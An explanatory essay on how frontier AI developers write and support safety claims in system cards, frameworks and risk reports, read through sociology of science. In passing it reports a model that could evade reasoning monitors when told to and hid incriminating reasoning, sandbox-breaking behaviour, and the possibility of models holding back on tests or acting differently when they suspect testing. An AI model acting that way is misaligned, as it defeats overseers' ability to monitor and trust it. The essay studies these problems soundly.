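# How AI developers make, check and use safety claims about their models

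## What a safety claim says and where it appears

A safety claim is an AI developer's statement that a model, the safeguards around it or the company's conduct keeps some risk acceptably low. The models are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and code and can now write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, publish safety claims when they release a model, partly by choice and partly because some laws now require it. They most often discuss the danger that a model will help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and the danger that it will act against the wishes of the people running it.

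Most of the support for these claims comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The company that sells the model usually runs them. For example, Anthropic itself ran most of the tests behind its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, with strict safeguards for the public and looser ones for vetted customers.) So the reader usually starts from a company's account of its own tests and has to work out exactly what the company is claiming.

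### The documents

The model card is the oldest type of document that carries safety claims. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues posted the idea in 2018 and published it at a conference in 2019. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) describes the original card as a short sheet that accompanied a trained model and covered its details, intended use, evaluation data and ethical considerations. Google still uses the name. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says it is meant to provide essential information on limitations, mitigations and safety performance, and that the company may update it later.

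A system card originally covered a model together with the product around it, including filters, monitoring and connected tools. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises from the whole system, and compares a bare model to an engine without a car. Anthropic and OpenAI now use the term for the report on tests and safeguards they publish with a new model. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 runs past 200 pages. The names are not a reliable guide to the contents. xAI calls its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) a model card in the document's second paragraph. Google publishes a model card and a separate safety and security report. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counts 14 pages in that model's card and 217 in its report, so someone who reads only the card misses nearly all the evidence.

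A safety framework is a company's published policy, set before any particular model, on thresholds (the levels of capability or risk at which it will act), how it will test for them, and what it will do when a model reaches one. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy and Meta its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers possible severe risks from powerful models, and its main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. A framework contains mostly promises rather than findings, but the findings in a system card constantly refer to it. Companies also rewrite their frameworks. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anyone comparing claims made at different times has to check that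 "below the threshold" refers to the same threshold in each.

A risk report is a periodic argument about the dangers from a developer's models taken together. In one such report, Anthropic organized the section on misalignment (a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend) around eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Claim 2 is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and Claim 7 is that the company's own threat modelling is sufficient. A list of limitations follows, starting with the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes. Safety claims are easiest to find in this format because the company has already numbered them.

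A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The term comes from industries such as nuclear power. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case, approved by a corporate governance body, before the general release of a model with critical capabilities. Developers rarely call what they publish a safety case, but Samadi argues that system cards work as safety cases in practice because each has to justify a release.

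Marketing pages carry the shortest safety claims. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises "robust safeguards" for cybersecurity and biology and refers readers to the system card for the rest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives strong safeguards as the reason everyone can have the model. The system card for the previous version is more specific. It says Anthropic had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak", a jailbreak being an input that gets a model past its safeguards. This claim describes a search and its result, and it covers only the most severe failures. A reader can ask who searched and for how long, but has much less to work with in the word "robust".

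### Five kinds of claim

Developers make five kinds of safety claim, though the wording varies. They say that the model cannot cause a particular harm, that it would not cause it, that safeguards would stop it, that the company followed its own policy, or that releasing the model adds little to existing risks. The distinction matters because different facts would refute each kind.

Google's position on Gemini 3.1 Pro and cyberattacks in February 2026 was a claim that the model cannot do the harm. According to ConductAtlas's summary, Google disclosed that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyber capability but not the Critical Capability Level. A claim like this is refuted if someone gets the model to do what the developer thought it could not, even once, by using better prompts, better tools or more time. Failed attempts support the claim but don't prove it, because a later attempt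 may be better.

OpenAI could not make the same claim about GPT-6 Astra, which it rates at the Critical level for cyber capability. Part of its argument is that Astra is less inclined to misbehave than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Because the claim is about rates, a single bad act would not refute it, but a higher rate than Sol's in real use would. Evidence that Astra behaves better when it suspects a test would badly weaken the claim. Even if the claim is true, the lower rate may still be unacceptable. OpenAI partly acknowledged these limits six days after release, when it added to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

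Meta's report on its model Muse Spark is a clear example of the claim that safeguards would stop the harm. As Samadi summarises it, Meta judged that the model's chemical and biological ability probably fell in a high-risk category before safeguards, and that several layers of safeguards reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level for use in Meta AI, the company's assistant. A reliable way to bypass the safeguards and get meaningful help with causing harm would refute this claim. The claim covers only Meta AI, so offering the same model another way would need a separate argument.

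Claims about changes in safeguards are worth checking closely. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic described the safeguards as equally robust. Both can be true if all the additional requests it let through were harmless. Checking this requires the block rate on dangerous requests.

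Some claims about safeguards concern past events, which makes them harder to check. Shortly before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that, based on retrospective testing, it believed its production safeguards would have prevented "the Hugging Face incident", which had exposed weaknesses in its controls over training and evaluation. Refuting this would require rerunning the incident with the safeguards on, which an outsider cannot do.

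A claim about the company's conduct needs different evidence. xAI wrote that it assessed Grok 4.20's dangerous capabilities "in accordance with" its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. Testing the model can't show whether that is true. A critic has to compare the framework with the record and look for a test that xAI skipped or a deadline that it missed. If the framework is weak, the claim can be true even when the model is dangerous. Disputes about such claims are often about dates and definitions. In spring 2025 critics accused Google of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety documentation it had promised to governments. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged was "inaccurate". By then it had published a six-page model card, and it promised a fuller report once the final version of the model was ready.

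Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, claims that the release adds little risk. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release and which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying properties. This argument depends on the assessment of Fable 5 being right. Less than six weeks later, in the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. That does not show that Opus 5 added risk, but it changes the baseline for the comparison. For misuse, the comparison also has to include safeguards, because a somewhat weaker model with looser safeguards can add risk. Anthropic notes in the Fable 5.1 card that the model's cyber safeguards are more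 likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The test for added misuse risk is whether people can complete a harmful task with the new model that they could not complete with anything already available.

### Taking one sentence apart

Sorting a claim shows what could refute it but not how the developer reached it. To examine the developer's reasoning, a reader can use the parts of an everyday argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). The claim is what the speaker wants others to accept, and the grounds are the facts offered for it. The warrant is the rule that permits the step from those facts to the claim. A qualifier marks how strongly the speaker holds the claim, and a rebuttal states the conditions under which the step would fail.

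Developers sometimes state all the main parts of a safety argument. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 (the grounds) and concluded that Fable 5 would be similar (the claim) because the two are the same underlying model (the warrant). Readers can then see which part to dispute, perhaps by arguing that Fable's extra safeguards change how the product behaves.

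More often, some parts of the claim are missing. In the September 2026 card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 "falls short of the CB-2 threshold for functionally replacing rare expert talent" and called such talent the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. CB-2 is the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

The claim is that the model is below the threshold. The evidence for it comes later in the card, in a chapter of human-run and automated evaluations. The automated evaluations relevant to CB-2 involve modelling and designing RNA sequences, and predicting whether variants of a virus's protein shell will package properly.

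The argument needs two warrants, and Anthropic supplies one. Its remark about the limiting factor connects the threshold to the danger: a would-be weapon maker who lacks rare experts cannot build the weapon if the model cannot stand in for them. The missing warrant, which is the more contestable, would connect the tests to the threshold by giving a reason to think a model that does only this well on RNA design cannot stand in for a rare expert. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes things a test can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from abstractions such as intelligence, for which a test gives only indirect evidence. Claims about abstractions need more evidence, and "functionally replacing rare expert talent" is much closer to intelligence than to arithmetic.

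Anthropic qualifies the judgement by saying it holds it "with some uncertainty", but gives no figure. The summary includes no rebuttal, so the reader has to supply one. The claim fails if better prompting or tools would have raised the scores, or if the model held back during the tests. Even if the claim is true, a model that stays under CB-2 could still make a novel weapon easier to build if something other than expert talent is the real bottleneck.

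In the first half of the same sentence, Anthropic judges that the model does have CB-1 capabilities, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. For known weapons, the company therefore relies on safeguards and no longer claims that the model cannot help.

### The shift of 2025

Until the spring of 2025, developers generally defended their releases, where biology was concerned, by saying that their models lacked dangerous abilities. That April, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that as models became more capable, safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Its *System card* described trials of how much the model helped people trying to acquire a biological weapon, probing by experts, and a series of virology tasks. After these tests, Anthropic could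 not rule out that the model gave dangerous help, so it released the model under ASL-3, a stricter tier of protections in its policy. Samadi points out that Anthropic did this without having determined that the model crossed the threshold. By the end of the summer, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also said that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities, and that they had protections in place.

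A developer can easily establish that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, and it then no longer has to prove that the capability is absent. Instead it has to show that its safeguards work, which takes more evidence and more kinds of it. To show that a model is incapable, a developer needs weak results from a serious effort to draw out the model's best performance. To show that safeguards contain a capable model, it needs evidence that its filters recognise the whole range of dangerous requests, hold against people trying to beat them, and are switched on for every customer and every route to the model. It also needs evidence that nobody can steal the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, since a thief could run the model without filters. Testing the model cannot provide this last kind of evidence, which concerns locks, staff and networks. Anthropic's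 security standard in 2025, for example, did not cover theft by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle the weights.

The change also affects who can check a claim. A test of raw ability needs a version of the model without safeguards, which only the developer can provide. Anyone with an account can test the safeguards of a public product by attacking them. Outsiders can see almost nothing of a developer's security against theft.

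Newer reports assess both the model and its safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against misuse thresholds in one part and covers misuse safeguards in another, with separate tests of the safeguards' coverage and their resistance to attack. In the summary that Mowshowitz quotes, Google says it cannot rule out that the model without mitigations is approaching the company's first-level thresholds for cyberattacks and for biological information, and that it relies on mitigations to ensure the model "remains safe to use".

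Developers still claim that their models lack certain dangerous capabilities, but now at the next capability level up. Anthropic still makes such a claim at CB-2, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro saying that it had reached no Critical Capability Level at all. Developers can have to abandon these claims quickly, though. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 3 September it had concluded that Astra meets that level, and it released the model the same day. The safety argument now rests on the model's good behaviour and on safeguards, which include monitors that read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's own findings on those monitors are mixed. It found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating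 information into that reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to try.

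## What the sociology of knowledge asks about a technical test

Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the CB-2 threshold depends on an unstated inference from scores on tasks such as RNA design to the abilities of a rare human expert. Scientists and engineers make such inferences every day, usually without objection. Since the 1970s, a small group of sociologists has concentrated on cases where somebody did object, because a dispute makes people spell out what they normally take for granted. Their field, the sociology of scientific knowledge, studies how groups of experts come to agree that something is true.

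The classic studies of technical tests in the sociology of knowledge concern gravitational waves, nuclear missiles and jet engines, and all of them are older than today's language models. They are useful here because in each case people had to decide what a test that someone else ran under artificial conditions showed about the world outside, and readers of a system card face the same problem.

### Explaining the claims one believes

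David Bloor set out the field's ground rules in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). He was the philosopher in a small unit at the University of Edinburgh that taught science students about science and society, where he worked with the sociologist Barry Barnes and the historian Steven Shapin. In Briatte's *Interview with David Bloor* (2007), Bloor traced the approach to the scientific backgrounds all three shared. He said they were used to looking for causes and treated beliefs the same way.

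Freedman (2005) lists Bloor's four rules as causality, impartiality, symmetry and reflexivity. Causality means finding out what brought a belief about, and the causes need not all be social. Impartiality means studying true beliefs as well as false ones, and successes as well as failures. Symmetry means explaining all of these with the same types of cause. Reflexivity means that sociologists should accept explanations of this kind for their own conclusions.

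Bloor's symmetry rule is that failed and successful claims should be explained by the same kinds of causes. Experts usually have evidence for their claims, and they also work with deadlines and a boss, whether or not the claims hold up. People break the rule when they put a failed claim down to money, ambition or wishful thinking and a successful one down to the evidence. For example, Anthropic moved its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low. A reader who puts the first rating down to commercial pressure and the second down to honest science has broken the rule, because Anthropic was selling models and its staff had test results both times.

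To apply the rule to AI, a researcher picks pairs of claims, one that a developer kept and one that it revised or withdrew. For both claims, she collects the drafts, the test logs, the definition of the threshold at the time, and the names of the people who signed off, and then interviews those people. For each evaluation, she asks whether the developer could have published the opposite result and who would have had to agree to it. Outsiders seldom get the drafts and logs, so they compare published versions and have to guess what happened in between.

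### When a test finds nothing

Harry Collins's case concerned the detection of gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space and time from violent cosmic events. Around 1970 the American physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected them with large metal bars at room temperature. Other groups built detectors, and most found nothing.

Collins was a doctoral student when he started to follow the argument over Weber's claim to have seen gravitational waves. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how he went from laboratory to laboratory interviewing the scientists, eight times in 1972 and 14 times after that. He drove across the United States in 1972 and went back in 1975, and he collected the reasons people gave for changing their minds (Collins, 2011). By about 1975 only Weber believed that he had seen the waves, and he never gave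 up the claim before his death in 2000.

Collins wanted to know how the physicists had reached their conclusion, since the negative results alone could not have forced them to. Suppose a physicist wants to know whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth. She has to build a good detector and look. To know whether her detector is good, she has to see whether it gives the right result, and the right result depends on whether detectable waves reach the Earth. Collins calls this circle the experimenter's regress. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) explains that it arises because experimenting is a skill that depends on tacit knowledge, which nobody can fully write down. No checklist can establish that someone has done an experiment well, so people judge the experiment by its result, and here the result was in dispute.

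Weber could therefore answer every failure to find the waves by doubting the detector used. He also defended his own detector, suggesting in a remark quoted by Nautilus that the antenna might be "operating in a more sensitive mode than ordinarily assumed". In Collins's account, scientists rejected the claim only when some of them made a determined effort to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent.

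Weber's critics checked the detectors without gravitational waves by giving the bars an electrostatic pulse of known size and seeing whether the apparatus registered it. In a chapter of *Changing Order* (1985), Collins argued that this calibration need not have settled anything, because Weber could have denied that an electrostatic pulse resembles a gravitational wave. In Collins's view, Weber's case would have lasted longer if he had rejected the comparison.

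When testers look for a dangerous ability and don't find it, they face the same circularity. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to elicit it. The best evidence of good elicitation would be that it brought out the ability, but nobody yet knows whether the model has it. A researcher who wants to use Collins's idea can read what the developer has published about elicitation, including how many hours the testers spent, which tools they gave the model, and whether they used a version without safeguards. Cases in which a second team got a higher score from the same model are even more useful, because the two teams then have to argue about what counts as competent testing. In interviews, the researcher can ask testers how they decided to stop and how they would have known if they had done the work badly.

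Calibration helps with AI too. The later gravitational wave collaboration tested its own staff with blind injections, fake signals that a few people secretly inserted into the detectors. Collins watched the scientists analyse two of these, named the Equinox Event and Big Dog, and found that the scientists still had to agree on many assumptions that no calculation could prove. An AI developer could run a similar test by training a model to hide an ability and giving it to the evaluators without telling them. If they found the ability, their null results on other models would deserve more trust. A critic could still object that a planted ability is easier to find than one picked up in ordinary training, much as Weber could have objected to the electrostatic pulse.

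### Whether the test is like the real thing

Both objections question whether two situations are alike. Trevor Pinch, a sociologist who had worked with Collins, built his account of testing around this question in *Testing—One, Two, Three … Testing!* (1993). People test a technology to learn how it will behave in use, or why it failed. The result applies to actual use only if the test resembles that use in the respects that matter. No two situations are alike in every respect, so somebody has to decide which differences to ignore. This decision is the similarity judgement, and a critic can reopen it at any time by pointing to a difference the testers ignored.

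A clear example comes from Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. The United States could not test the accuracy of its missiles by firing them at the Soviet Union, so the Air Force launched them from California to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. In a war, the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic, through a slightly different gravitational field and on a path that none had taken.

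Critics at the time focused on bias, which an article in The New York Review of Books defined as the distance between the centre of a scatter of missiles and the centre of the target. Missiles can land close together but far from the target, so a tight cluster at Kwajalein would not show that they could hit a silo in Siberia. The test data were secret, so the article relied on interviews with scientists and former officials. Defenders of the missiles answered that they understood gravity and guidance well enough to correct for the different route. MacKenzie found that people's views on how closely the tests resembled a real attack often matched their interests. People who wanted the Air Force to keep investing in bombers, for example, had a reason to stress the differences.

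Neither side could run the decisive test, but similarity judgements can sometimes be checked. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX-8 airliner needed little further proof because it had performed successfully on a military tanker, the KC-46. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots. Fatal crashes followed, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year. Comparing the two systems in use could have shown beforehand that Boeing's judgement was wrong.

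AI developers often make such judgements. OpenAI took simulated coding tasks as a guide to how Astra would behave in real use, and Anthropic took results for Mythos 5 as a guide to Fable 5. A researcher following Pinch would list the differences between the test and the use, such as the tools available, the length of the task, and the patience of the person giving the instructions. She would then search the system card, the safety framework and any exchange with regulators or outside testers to find out who decided that each difference didn't matter, and on what evidence. It would be most useful to identify which single difference, if it mattered, would reverse the conclusion, and to check whether anyone has varied it.

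A language model may behave differently when its instructions look like a test. The missile tests at Kwajalein did not have this problem, because being on a test range does not change how a missile flies.

### Who feels certain

MacKenzie also noticed that confidence in the missiles depended on how far people were from producing the knowledge about them. According to *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998), the people who produce the knowledge tend to be somewhat uncertain, because they have seen the awkward results and the assumptions. The most certain people are a step further away, committed to the programme and using its results without producing them. The least certain are outsiders who distrust the institution or favour a rival technology. MacKenzie therefore calls it an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most and the ignorant to fear it. On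 a graph of uncertainty against distance, the line starts fairly high, dips and then rises higher than before, and the dip is the certainty trough.

A British microchip called VIPER fits the pattern. Its developers, at a Ministry of Defence research establishment, had tried to prove mathematically that its design was correct. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) quotes the magazine *New Scientist* calling it "the mathematically perfect chip". A businessman spent much of his firm's limited capital on a licence. Computer scientists in Cambridge and in Austin, Texas, then sharply criticised the claim of proof. The businessman sued, but his company failed before a court could hear the case. The journalists and the buyer were at the distance from the work where MacKenzie would expect the most confidence.

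The trough is a sketch that MacKenzie drew from several pieces of research. He gives no unit of distance and no way to measure the depth of the dip. The trough also doesn't show who is right, since testers may worry about flaws that turn out to be trivial and a hostile outsider may be correct.

A researcher studying AI can ask people at different distances from the same result how likely it is to be wrong and what would make it wrong. These people might be the employee who ran the evaluation, the sales or policy staff who quote it, the official who relies on it, and a critic who works elsewhere. Without interviews, she can follow one finding from the detailed chapter of a system card to its summary, the launch announcement and the product page, noting where the qualifications disappear. Anthropic, for example, describes safeguards more carefully in a system card than on a product page. This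 is weak evidence for a certainty trough, because the card and the page describe different versions and product pages are always short. Only interviews could show whether the people who write the product pages are more certain than the testers or just briefer.

### Birds and jet engines

*Epistemological Chicken* (Downer, 2009) examines a test that looks too simple to argue about. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new jet engine only after it has been shown to withstand swallowing birds. In the main test, as Downer describes it, engineers fix the engine to an outdoor stand, run it up to maximum climbing speed and fire an unplucked four-pound chicken into it from a compressed-air cannon. For very large engines, the bird weighs eight pounds. Other tests use a volley of eight 1.5-pound birds or sixteen three-ounce birds. An engine fails if it disintegrates, catches fire,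 throws blade fragments through its housing or will not shut down. In the tests with smaller birds, it also fails if it loses more than a quarter of its power.

The first arguments about the engine test concern the birds. The FAA prefers them freshly killed, because a badly thawed bird may contain ice. It specifies their weight but not their species, so engineers use chickens, which are cheap but which engines rarely hit in flight. When a cormorant extensively damaged an American Airlines engine in 2004, the airline's spokesperson said the bird was chunkier and bonier than most. Critics also doubt that sixteen small birds fired in neat succession are much like a flock. One airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas. The FAA does not require volleys of large birds, although geese fly in flocks and investigators concluded that geese caused US Airways Flight 1549 to ditch in the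 Hudson River in January 2009.

The cannon fires birds at 200 knots, roughly the speed of an airliner at take-off, but critics point out that aircraft may fly at 250 knots or more below 10,000 feet. The FAA replies that a faster bird puts less stress on the critical part of the blade, which the Airline Pilots Association calls an unproven assumption. Downer followed the exchange further and found that both sides relied on untested assumptions.

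A researcher who wants to do the same for AI needs to look where people argue about test design, such as public comments on safety frameworks, reports by outside testers and criticisms of a benchmark. Anthropic's automated CB-2 tasks are a stand-in, like the chicken, because RNA design is a safe and convenient neighbour of the work the company worries about. For each simplification, the researcher asks why the testers made it and which way it biases the result. If the FAA is right about speed, its test is harsher than a real collision, so a pass is stronger evidence of safety. But if a proxy task is harder than the dangerous one, a model may fail the proxy and still manage the dangerous task, so the failure is weaker evidence of safety.

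In the published version of his essay, Downer notes that the FAA may order a retest when an engine fails because two birds hit the same blade, and also when it passes because the birds missed the designated points. AI evaluators should likewise be able to say how they handle both surprisingly high and surprisingly low scores. If they investigate only the high ones, looking for leaked answers or a faulty grader, the errors that remain will mostly be scores that are too low.

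Downer calls the safety of modern air travel indisputable, but he has changed his emphasis on how anybody can know this. In January 2009 he warned against thinking that we can know a complex system before we have long experience with it. In the version published that summer, he extended the warning to systems we have long experience with. In *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer 2016), he makes an exception for jetliners but not for nuclear reactors. Airlines fly large fleets for decades, and manufacturers change their designs cautiously, so the record of older aircraft is good evidence about new ones.

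AI models have huge numbers of users but little of that stability. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September. A developer can learn something about the new version from experience with the old one, but how much depends on another judgement about how similar the two are.

### Research on AI so far

Researchers have applied little of this to individual AI evaluations. They have mostly studied the people in the field, its published papers or the general form of its arguments.

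Critics often cite *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which treats the people who work on severe risks from AI as an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. The paper examines four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It finds that building the community and producing its knowledge support each other. For example, a student can find the ideas on a forum, get career advice from the same circle, join a company that builds models, and then help shape what the company and policymakers think about risk. Grants from the FTX Future Fund, a charity tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, also expanded the community in 2022 before the exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community converged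 on a narrow set of technical solutions and did not engage with work outside its own boundaries.

The authors deliberately left out parallel groups, such as AI ethics researchers who concentrate on present harms. Their study therefore cannot show whether forums, prizes and shared funders set AI safety apart or are typical of a young field. Bloor's symmetry principle would require studying AI safety's critics in the same way. The authors also describe a community rather than how any particular test was made, so their findings give reason to ask who designed an evaluation and whom they consulted, but not to think that the evaluation is wrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly criticises the field's distance from universities, but acknowledges that this distance also spared researchers some academic baggage.

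*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Technical researchers valued studies of human subjects less than others did and worked across disciplines less often. Yet several technical interviewees criticised other technical researchers for reducing complicated harms to a single number. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, and those who agreed to an interview were probably already interested in human research, so the real divide may be wider.

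Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment, the work of making models act as people intend. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations seriously. Navaie coded this small sample alone and calculates that the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, by contrast, fell because several groups built detectors and tried to repeat his results. A safety result that nobody tries to repeat can go undisputed whether or not it is sound.

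*Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) makes the most ambitious theoretical argument. It draws on Didier Bigo, a scholar of international security who studied how officials use routines to manage fears about migration or terrorism. Carrying out these routines puts the officials in a position to say what is secure. Spelda and Stritecky call this securitisation and see the same process at AI companies.

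Spelda and Stritecky start from the limits of the tools. Developers train models on human preferences, which makes the models better at following instructions but cannot remove every harmful ability. Red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave, cannot find everything that the training missed. They compare this to ordinary software, where the number of possible paths through a program grows so fast that nobody can test them all. Passing tests supports a prediction about the program but never guarantees its behaviour. Since the tools cannot provide the guarantees that the public wants, Spelda and Stritecky conclude that the practices themselves made safety claims acceptable. Developers acknowledge the problem, announce a research programme and point to testing already under way. As evidence that this succeeded, they cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI,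 which gave red teaming an official role. Biden's successor rescinded the order in January 2025.

The point about guarantees is right, but most developers claim only that a risk is low or acceptable, and imperfect tests can support that. Spelda and Stritecky themselves cite evidence that filters on a model's inputs and outputs make jailbreaks harder. They collected no new data and did not ask officials why they wrote red teaming into the order. The officials may have thought it worked. Spelda and Stritecky's argument also fits poorly with Bloor's rule, because they bring in social practices to explain acceptance after they have found the technical support inadequate. People accept well-supported claims through routines and announcements too. The securitisation reading would be much stronger if someone compared two claims that regulators accepted, one with good evidence behind it and one without.

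### Objections and replies

A social cause does not refute a claim. Bloor's own rules imply this, since he expects true beliefs to have social causes too. A company may call its model safe because it needs the revenue, and the model may still be safe. But a social cause can make the company's statement weaker evidence. If the company would have said the same thing whatever the tests had shown, a reader learns nothing about the model's safety from it. If the pressure only shortened the testing, the reader can focus on what the testers left out. Freedman stresses that Bloor's programme is purely descriptive. It explains why people hold a belief but doesn't tell anyone whether to share it.

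Philosophers and physicists have made the harsher charge that sociologists of knowledge are relativists who treat science as one story among many. The physicist Alan Sokal led the attack in the 1990s, in a quarrel known as the Science Wars. The philosopher Paul Boghossian later named the view they objected to "equal validity", meaning that there are many equally valid ways of knowing the world. Bloor told Briatte that his critics had invented this position for him. Symmetry means being equally curious about true and false beliefs, which makes sense only if some beliefs are true and others false. Bloor does call himself a relativist, by which he means that no scientific knowledge is absolute or beyond revision, but he rejects the idea that anything goes.

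Collins replies differently, and now calls himself a methodological relativist. He once thought he was showing that the physical world is a social construct, but by 1981 he had decided that nobody could prove this. When he explains why scientists believe something, he does not let himself say that they believe it because it is true, since that would end the inquiry too early. When detectors picked up a gravitational wave on 14 September 2015, Collins was convinced within days and happily called it real. As a sociologist, he still set out to explain, without appealing to reality, why nobody in the mainstream doubted it.

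Collins leaves the material world out of the explanation as a matter of method, and Bloor objects to this. Bloor's version is more useful for judging a safety claim, because whether a model can write a working exploit is one of the causes of its score on a hacking test. An account of the score that leaves this out will be a poor guide to what the model might do next. Collins's rule is still useful in interviews, because it stops the researcher from accepting "we ran the test and it passed" as a complete answer.

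Bloor's fourth rule also applies to critics of AI developers, who have interests of their own. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about AI as a disaster in itself and want to focus on how particular systems fail within organisations. One of them, Andrew Smart, works at Google Research. Spelda and Stritecky recommend small specialised models over large general ones, and their critique of testing supports that recommendation. Academics gain attention by debunking industry claims. These interests don't make the critics' arguments wrong, just as revenue doesn't make Anthropic's wrong, but they are a reason for readers to ask what result would have changed a critic's mind.

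The strongest objection is that better measurement does settle some disputes. Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher of science, argued in 1994 that Weber's critics had good reasons for rejecting his results, including calibration, and that these reasons broke the regress. Collins answered that he had never called the critics irrational or replication impossible. The two positions are closer than the dispute suggests, because calibration was a good reason and physicists also had to agree to count it as one. But Collins's account underplays a point in Franklin's favor. Weber could maintain his claim only by supposing that his antenna worked in a way that nobody had tested, and each further reply of that kind would have made him less credible. A determined person can prolong a dispute indefinitely, but only with less and less plausible explanations.

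The 2015 detection also changed the rules for later experiments. Collins accepts that physicists can now judge a detector's competence by its results, because they agree on what a competent detector should find. AI evaluations can reach that point more easily with positive results than with null ones. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability ended the argument about whether testers had tried hard enough. A positive result can mislead, for example if the model had already seen the answers, but poor elicitation can't explain it. A null result could still be due to poor elicitation, though it becomes more convincing as more teams, with different methods and good reasons to want to succeed, try to find the ability and fail.

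## How developers produce the evidence

Anthropic made a long series of decisions before writing that Mythos 5.1 "falls short of the CB-2 threshold". A developer picks a danger, sets a threshold, chooses tasks to represent the danger, has the model attempt them and scores the attempts. It then weighs the scores against the opinions of experts and staff, approves a conclusion and writes it up. A careful developer could have decided differently at every step. Mythos 5.1 is a good example because Anthropic explained in the September 2026 system card how it ran its biological and chemical tests and why it reached its conclusion. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, which it also placed below CB-2.

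### Choosing the danger and the threshold

A threat model is a developer's account of who might use a model to do harm, and how. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. In CB-1, someone such as a science graduate makes a known weapon. In CB-2, a well-resourced team develops a new one, using the model in place of a world-leading specialist.

Science graduates are a concern because there are many of them. Well-resourced weapons teams are rarer, but they might make something that existing vaccines and treatments don't stop. A developer can recruit some science graduates and measure how much the model helps them. Nobody can recruit a sample of weapons teams, so the evidence on CB-2 has to be more indirect.

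Anthropic also chose to study long, multi-step projects rather than single questions, because making these weapons takes knowledge and skill and often fails. Single questions cost less to ask, and a tester can repeat them thousands of times. But a model can answer every question about a procedure correctly and still plan the whole project badly.

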